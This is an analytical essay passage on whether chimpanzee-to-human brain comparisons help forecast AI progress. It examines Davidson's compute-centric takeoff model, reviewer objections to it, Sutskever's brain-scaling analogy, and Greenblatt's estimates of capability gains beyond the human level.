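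Physical skill has lagged behind but is now improving quickly. RoboDojo tests how well an AI can use camera images to control a simulated two-armed robot. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of the model controlling real robots to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap. Anthropic adds that it never explicitly trained the model on some of these tasks, and that the model beat most AI systems built specifically for robots.

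These results weaken the claim that language models can't acquire physical skills. They don't show that the models have reached a chimpanzee's level, because RoboDojo has no animal scores for comparison. Its tasks are also much easier than moving through a forest, since the models control a simulated pair of arms on a fixed set of tasks. A chimpanzee has to balance, judge whether a branch will hold and recover from a slip, all in real time.

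"Chimpanzee-level" is ambiguous when a model is better than a chimpanzee at some tasks and worse at others. In an invented example, a chimpanzee scores 1 out of 100 for writing and 60 for handling objects, while a model scores 90 and 20. If both skills count equally, the chimpanzee averages about 31 and the model 55. If handling objects counts for nine-tenths of the total, the chimpanzee scores about 54 and the model 27. No fact about either of them determines which weighting is right.

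A single capability index doesn't show which tasks a model is better or worse at, even among language models. Ho and colleagues found that in 2025, Claude models did better on a programming test than their overall capability predicted, and several did worse than predicted on a test involving images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on images. Researchers also can't use the index to rate an animal that can't take any of its tests.

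Comparing one skill at a time could avoid the problem. In language, any model that can write a grammatical paragraph already surpasses every chimpanzee. GPT-2 could do that, and OpenAI used about 5,000 times as much compute to train GPT-4. For this skill, going from just above a chimpanzee to the level of an educated adult therefore took far more than a few times the compute, at least with the methods of those years. In robot control, the RoboDojo score more than doubled within months, but Anthropic hasn't published the compute used for either model, so we can't tell how much the improvement took.

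One could also define the starting point by compute instead of ability. If a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime of learning, a chimpanzee's performs about 2 to 3 × 10²³, close to the compute used to train GPT-3. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times the human figure, which would put it past the human level, but it lacked many human abilities, and GPT-3 had nothing like a chimpanzee's. Estimates of how much a brain computes are also so uncertain that both the human and chimpanzee figures could be off by orders of magnitude.

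Chimpanzees and people share nearly all of their design, senses and early learning, so it makes sense to ask what the human brain added. Language models don't fit this comparison because they start from human text instead of a body, and they take in a great deal of inherited knowledge before they can do anything physical. The steps from their present abilities to the full range of human abilities therefore differ from the steps our ancestors took. A defender of the argument can still claim that some future system will gain general intelligence suddenly, but that claim needs evidence about that kind of system, since no current model is in a position equivalent to the chimpanzee's.

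### Sutskever's plot

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the people most associated with scaling, drew a different lesson from comparing species. At the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024, he argued that pre-training in its current form would end. Compute was still growing, but there is only one internet, and developers had already used most of its text.

Sutskever then showed a plot of brain mass against body mass on logarithmic scales. Mammals in general lie along one line, but hominins lie along a steeper one. He took this shift in biological scaling as a precedent, suggesting that AI researchers might also find something other than pre-training to scale up.

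On a log-log plot of brain mass against body mass, the slope is the exponent of the power law relating them, often taken as about two-thirds for mammals. Hominin brains tripled in volume between *Australopithecus* and modern humans. If body mass rose from about 40 kg to 65 kg over the same period, the hominin slope is about 2.3.

The plot shows that hominin brains grew much faster than hominin bodies. It doesn't measure ability, so it can't show that each gram of brain became more useful. It also can't show whether a new kind of learning caused the change. Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts suggest that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain for its size. Someone who attributes human intelligence to more compute could therefore interpret the same steep line as a shift from enlarging the whole animal to enlarging the brain.

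Sutskever offered the plot as an analogy, and it works well enough as one. Later models give better support to his forecast about method. DeepSeek's R1 and GPT-5, both released within a year of his talk, gained more from a new kind of post-training than from added size. They don't establish that the next gain will come the same way, because developers can now scale up the new method too, and Epoch expected this to bring back the growth in training compute soon.

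## How forecasts use the comparison

Forecasters can use the ratio between chimpanzee and human brains to estimate the gap between a fairly weak AI and a strong one, then work out how long developers will need to close it. This method doesn't require a chimpanzee-level AI.

The fullest forecast of this kind is Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He asks how long it will take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that firms could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made it a priority. He admits that starting at 20% is fairly arbitrary, but AI might reach 5% through a single success such as driving, and by 50% it may already have transformed the economy.

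The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. In Davidson's central case, training the stronger AI takes 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms and training the weaker one takes 10³², so the gap is 10,000-fold.

### How brains suggest a narrow gap

Davidson suggests that chimpanzees might be able to do fewer than 20% of human cognitive tasks even if evolution had optimised them for the work. If so, the 20% level lies between chimpanzees and humans, and the gap from that level to human level is no larger than the gap between the two species. He estimates that the gap between the species is about ten times the training compute.

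He gets a similar figure from differences among people. Extrapolating from brain size and IQ, he estimates that a brain ten times as large would add about 120 IQ points, which he thinks is enough to cross the gap. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times the data, takes 100 times the compute, or two orders of magnitude more. If the amount of data stays the same, as it roughly does for a person with a larger brain, it takes only ten times the compute, or one order of magnitude more.

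### How Davidson arrived at four orders of magnitude

Most of his other evidence suggests a wider gap.

| Evidence | Gap, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Compute needed for human-level AI, and the limits of existing AI | Less than 9 |
| Gains from training compute in language models | About 5 |
| Brain size and ability | About 2 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller than otherwise |
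| Tasks that give feedback only after a long time | More than 5 |
| Davidson's best guess | About 4, with 1 to 8 plausible |

The upper limit comes from the state of AI in 2022, when the largest training run had used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, 11.5 orders of magnitude fewer than Davidson's estimate for human-level AI. He guessed that even 300 times as much compute would not have produced AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, which lowers the limit to about nine orders of magnitude.

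The estimate of five orders of magnitude comes from his impressions of GPT-2 and GPT-3. He guessed that crossing the gap might take two improvements as large as the one between those models. He estimated that each would take 300 times as much compute, so two would take 90,000 times as much. But by Ord's figures, GPT-3 used only about 75 times as much compute as GPT-2, which would reduce the estimate to just under four orders of magnitude.

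Davidson also looked at trends in language-model tests, which suggested that models would solve some tests with 10,000 times less compute than others. Since jobs vary more than these tests do, he expected the gap for the whole economy to be wider.

Slow feedback could widen the gap further. A next-word prediction can be checked within seconds, but a business plan may take months to succeed or fail. Suppose AI can learn 20% of tasks from ten-second attempts, but the hardest tasks need attempts lasting a month. If the number of attempts stays the same, training for the hardest tasks takes about 260,000 times as much compute, or 5.4 orders of magnitude more.

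Automating part of a job is difficult because the tasks in most jobs depend on each other. An AI that can take over a fifth of a job without a lengthy reorganisation may therefore already be close to doing all of it, which suggests a narrower gap between partial and full automation.

Davidson settled on a gap of four as a compromise. He thought a gap below two was hard to reconcile with how AI had improved with compute, and a gap well above five with how IQ varies with brain size. The brain evidence therefore lowers his estimate, since the rest of his list would suggest a gap of about five, perhaps more.

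### How long the gap takes to cross

The effective compute in the largest training run is the product of the developer's spending, the number of operations each dollar buys and the efficiency of the algorithms. Because these factors multiply, their continuous growth rates add. In a worked example, the full *Takeoff speeds report* assumes that spending grows at 30% a year and the other two at 40% each, for a total of 110%. With continuous compounding, effective compute triples every year, an increase of about half an order of magnitude.

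The crossing time in years is the gap in orders of magnitude divided by the growth rate. This table uses a constant rate of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year.

| Gap | Increase in effective compute | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (brain evidence accepted at face value) | 10 times | 2 years |
| 4 (Davidson's best guess) | 10,000 times | 8 years |
| 8 (top of his range) | 100 million times | 16 years |

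If we drop the brain evidence and use a gap of five, the crossing takes ten years. Davidson's central forecast would therefore change much more if he fully accepted the brain comparison than if he ignored it.

His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, also vary the growth rate. A gap of one order of magnitude with growth of two orders of magnitude a year gives a takeoff of six months, while a gap of eight with growth of 0.5 a year gives 16 years. Pairing a narrow gap with fast growth makes some sense, because if human-level AI is fairly easy to train, developers will still be using only a small share of the world's chips when they reach the 20% level, and they can cross a narrow gap quickly by using a larger share.

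### What the feedback loops add

These calculations leave out any help that AI gives to AI research. Suppose AI takes over half of the research tasks. Researchers can then concentrate on the other half, so the rate of progress at least doubles. It can rise further because many copies of the AI can do far more of the automated work than people did, although the remaining human tasks limit the gain. In Davidson's model, automating a fraction *x* of the tasks multiplies output by between

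1/(1 − *x*) and 1/(1 − *x*)³

which is between 1.25 and 2 times for a fifth of the tasks, and between 2 and 8 times for half.

Faster research improves algorithms and chips, which lets developers train AI that can automate still more research. AI also enlarges the economy and attracts investors, so developers can afford larger training runs. In Davidson's full model, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about 12 years without automation and about five with it. The 12 years exceed the simple estimate of eight because the full model includes more bottlenecks. Over the five years, effective compute grows about sixfold a year on average.

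Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, and 80% of the results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. His own best guess had a similar median of three years, but he allowed more for sudden jumps that would shorten takeoff and practical delays that would lengthen it.

Because of the feedback loops, if the compute needed for human-level AI is held fixed, a narrower gap makes takeoff faster but human-level AI arrives later. If the requirement is 10³⁶ operations, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10³² with a gap of four orders of magnitude, but only at 10³⁵ with a gap of one. With the narrower gap, AI gives researchers much less help along the way. Someone who accepts the chimpanzee comparison should therefore expect a more abrupt takeoff, but not necessarily an earlier one.

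Without the comparison, the forecast would still depend partly on the human brain. Davidson based his estimate of the compute needed for human-level AI on Cotra's work, which relies partly on how much the human brain computes. This requirement affects takeoff speed even more than the gap does. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ operations, the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 to 1.7 years.

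### Objections to the estimate of the gap

A reviewer of Davidson's draft, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, argued that brain evidence gives only a lower limit on the gap, possibly a very loose one, because the gap depends on how much harder some tasks are than others for a machine. Two tasks that require the same intelligence from a person may require very different amounts of compute from an AI.

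Suppose, with invented numbers, that the range of intelligence people need for different jobs corresponds to one order of magnitude of compute, and that some tasks suit machines so badly that they need up to four more. The gap could then be up to five orders of magnitude, but a comparison of brains would reveal only the one that comes from differences in intelligence.

The reviewer also objected to averaging lower limits. If one witness says a man is over 1.6 metres tall and another says he is over 1.8, we should conclude that he is over 1.8, not average the two and conclude that he is over 1.7. By this reasoning, the differences between AI tests should count for more than the brain evidence because they imply a wider gap.

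Davidson's full report does call the brain figures low-end estimates, and the difficulty of automating part of a job is a separate reason to expect a narrower gap. But he also used the brain evidence to argue against a gap well above five, which a lower limit can't support, so the reviewer seems right on this point.

The same reasoning weakens the chimpanzee comparison. Primate brains have similar designs, so the reviewer would expect an enlarged primate brain to overtake humans at nearly everything at once, within about a factor of two in size. An AI with a different design would probably become useful in many fields before it overtook people in all of them. The reviewer didn't consider this conclusive, because an AI might be so far ahead in some fields that its weaknesses elsewhere hardly mattered, just as people's slower running matters little compared with their ability to build cars.

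Another objection concerns Davidson's assumption that larger brains learn from more data. The reviewer found some support for this across species. Human infants begin to search for fully hidden objects at about eight months and other great apes at about five, and humans have roughly twice as many cortical neurons. However, the ratio isn't constant in the reviewer's figures, which range from eight weeks per billion cortical neurons in cats to two in humans. The reviewer knew of no similar evidence from comparing people with each other, and so thought the IQ-based estimate should be one order of magnitude instead of two.

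Some criticisms suggest a faster takeoff. Davidson treats an algorithmic improvement as multiplying compute by a fixed factor, but the reviewer cited a study in which the advantage of transformers (the design behind current language models) over an older kind of network grew with scale. If that pattern continued from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ operations, the advantage would grow about 150-fold. This would fit Ngo's point that some ideas help more when compute is plentiful, and it would mean that Davidson's growth rates are too low.

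Another critic examined the model's code and found that the gap also determines how hard the easiest tasks are. If we decide that human-level AI needs 1,000 times more compute than we thought, but leave the 20% level where it was, the model predicts that AI will be able to do 6% of tasks about two and a half years earlier, although we have learned nothing about those tasks. The critic concluded that we can learn about the real world from the model's results only if we have separate reasons to trust its structure.

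### The possibility of a sudden jump

The gap measures only how much compute the last stretch takes, whereas Yudkowsky argues that the jump comes from a change of design. Davidson also considered that argument, as Scott Alexander describes in his Astral Codex Ten review.

Christiano objected that evolution wasn't selecting for technology. Davidson replied with a thought experiment in which evolution selects only for speed. It produces cheetahs and falcons, and then, by accident, slow-moving humans who invent cars and rockets. In this scenario, general intelligence beats every specialised design even at the task evolution was selecting for.

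Davidson thought the example should raise our confidence in a sudden jump only slightly. He judged such evidence to be two to three times as likely if jumps of this kind were coming as if they were not, so someone who began with a 2% belief in a jump would end up at 4 to 6%. He noted that nobody has watched evolution select for speed in this way, that it would be only one example, and that AI research works differently from evolution. He tentatively put the chance of a substantial jump around the human level, meaning more than ten years of earlier progress at once, at about 6%.

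Alexander added that somebody clever enough might invent a new kind of AI now, without waiting for compute to reach a certain level. The effective FLOP gap can't represent that possibility well, however narrow we make it.

### The forecast and what has happened since

From the largest training run of mid-2022 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, training compute grew by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, close to the 0.6 a year that Davidson's slides give for the previous decade. GPT-5 then probably broke the trend by using less compute than GPT-4.5, so in Davidson's terms its advantage over GPT-4.5 counts as better software.

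Davidson seems to have expected investment to rise later than it did. In his model, investors "wake up" when AI can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, worth roughly $3 trillion a year. His best guess for the date was around 2034, which Alexander already found far too conservative in 2023. Davidson estimated that the world spent about $20 billion a year on AI software research. By 2025, OpenAI alone expected to spend about $9 billion on compute for research. The two figures don't cover quite the same things, but investors don't seem to have waited for AI to reach the 6% level.

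The reviewer had warned that a new "chain of thought" technique, which gets a model to reason step by step, might quickly bring AI to human level. Epoch AI's rough estimate of the pre-training saved by reasoning models puts their gain at about one order of magnitude of effective compute, a quarter of Davidson's best guess for the gap. This was a large step of the kind the reviewer described, but AI still couldn't do every cognitive task afterwards.

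The length of takeoff is harder to check. Davidson acknowledged that nobody has a straightforward way to measure the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily perform. Without such a measure, we can't tell when AI reaches 20% and takeoff begins.

### What ten times more compute buys above the human level

Davidson's gap ends at the level of human professionals. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (Redwood Research, 2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates what further increases in effective compute would achieve. He starts from AI that has fully automated AI research at one company and assumes it works nearly as well as the best human researchers. His median guess is that effective compute will then grow by six orders of magnitude within a year.

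He estimates that each tenfold increase buys three things together:

- three times as many copies of the AI
- 1.25 times the speed
- an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations, measured against the people in a given profession

In a profession with two million members, someone three standard deviations above the median ranks about 2,700th, and someone five above would be slightly better than its best member. Six tenfold increases add 7.2 standard deviations, so an AI that begins slightly below the best humans ends up about six standard deviations above them. In Greenblatt's scenario, the number of copies also grows from 20,000 working at 50 times human speed to about 20 million working at 200 times human speed.

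He bases his figure of 1.2 mainly on AI systems. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 to 1.9 standard deviations on five exams, with an average of 1.2, and he estimates that it had 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute. OpenAI's reasoning models also improved by about one standard deviation per generation on programming and mathematics contests, and each generation used roughly ten times as much compute as the last.

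Brain size gives a much higher figure. Greenblatt assumes that a brain 12% (one standard deviation) larger goes with an IQ 0.3 standard deviations higher. A tenfold increase in brain size equals about 20 successive 12% increases, so the gain is six standard deviations. If data has to grow along with the model, ten times the compute is enough for a model only about three times as large, and the gain is three standard deviations.

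| Basis of the estimate | Gain per tenfold increase | Gain from six increases |
|---|---|---|
| Exams and contests taken by AI | About 1 | 6 |
| Greenblatt's best guess | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| Brain size, with more data | 3 | 18 |
| Brain size alone | 6 | 36 |

The figure of six falls to between four and five if we use the correlations of 0.19 and 0.24 from the large studies of brain volume. Greenblatt adds that ageing, like harmful mutations, may make the benefit of a larger brain look bigger than it is. He mentions chimpanzees only once, as a hint that larger brains have more synapses per neuron. If they do, a larger brain uses more extra compute than its size suggests, so each tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller gain.

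He gives the AI results more weight but says the brain evidence raises his best guess somewhat. He calls the whole exercise speculative, with "huge error bars".

### The further premise

Like the overshoot claim, these estimates assume that more compute keeps increasing ability beyond the human level. Brain comparisons can't establish this because they include no mind more capable than a human's. Exams designed for people can't either, because a model's score can't rise once it answers every question correctly.

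Greenblatt's best evidence for the premise comes from Go. He thinks the best Go program that developers could build now would easily beat the strongest player from a billion Earths. This shows that human ability is not a ceiling in every field, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play itself millions of times. Greenblatt accepts that in some fields returns may diminish sharply soon after the human level, even if there is no sign of this among people.

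Davidson also expected AI to pass the human level quickly, probably reaching superintelligence in less than a year, but his main reason was the number of AI researchers, not brain size. In a calculation that Astral Codex Ten quotes, 20,000 people take two years to double the efficiency of AI software, or 40,000 researcher-years. Davidson assumes that the next doubling after human-level AI will be 100 times harder and take four million. If developers can then run 100 million AI researchers, each as productive as a person, the work takes 0.04 years, or about two weeks. (Davidson rounds this up to a month.)

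The calculation assumes that 100 million researchers can divide the work efficiently and won't have to wait for experiments or training runs. If either assumption is wrong, the doubling could take much longer. Neither assumption depends on how human brains compare with chimpanzee brains.

### Measuring AI progress directly

Greenblatt also describes a method that doesn't use evidence from brains. Suppose AI takes two years to progress from the level of a median employee at an AI company to the level of its best researchers, a gap he puts at about three standard deviations. If automated research then produces five years' worth of progress in one year, AI should improve by two and a half times that gap, or about 7.5 standard deviations, which is close to his other estimate of 7.2.

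This method measures AI's ability to do AI research, the field that matters most for takeoff. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that Greenblatt cites, also marks its stages by abilities in this field, such as outperforming human programmers and later human researchers.

The method has to account for how much AI was already speeding up research. If AI made research three times as fast on average during the last year before full automation, that year contained three years of progress at the old rate. An AI's improvement from median to best in that year would therefore have taken three years without AI's help, so five more years' worth of progress at the old rate would bring only 1.7 such improvements instead of five.

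Forecasters can't use the method properly until AI has passed through the range of human researchers, because only then will they know how long that took. Until then they have to guess the main input, as Davidson had to guess the size of the gap.
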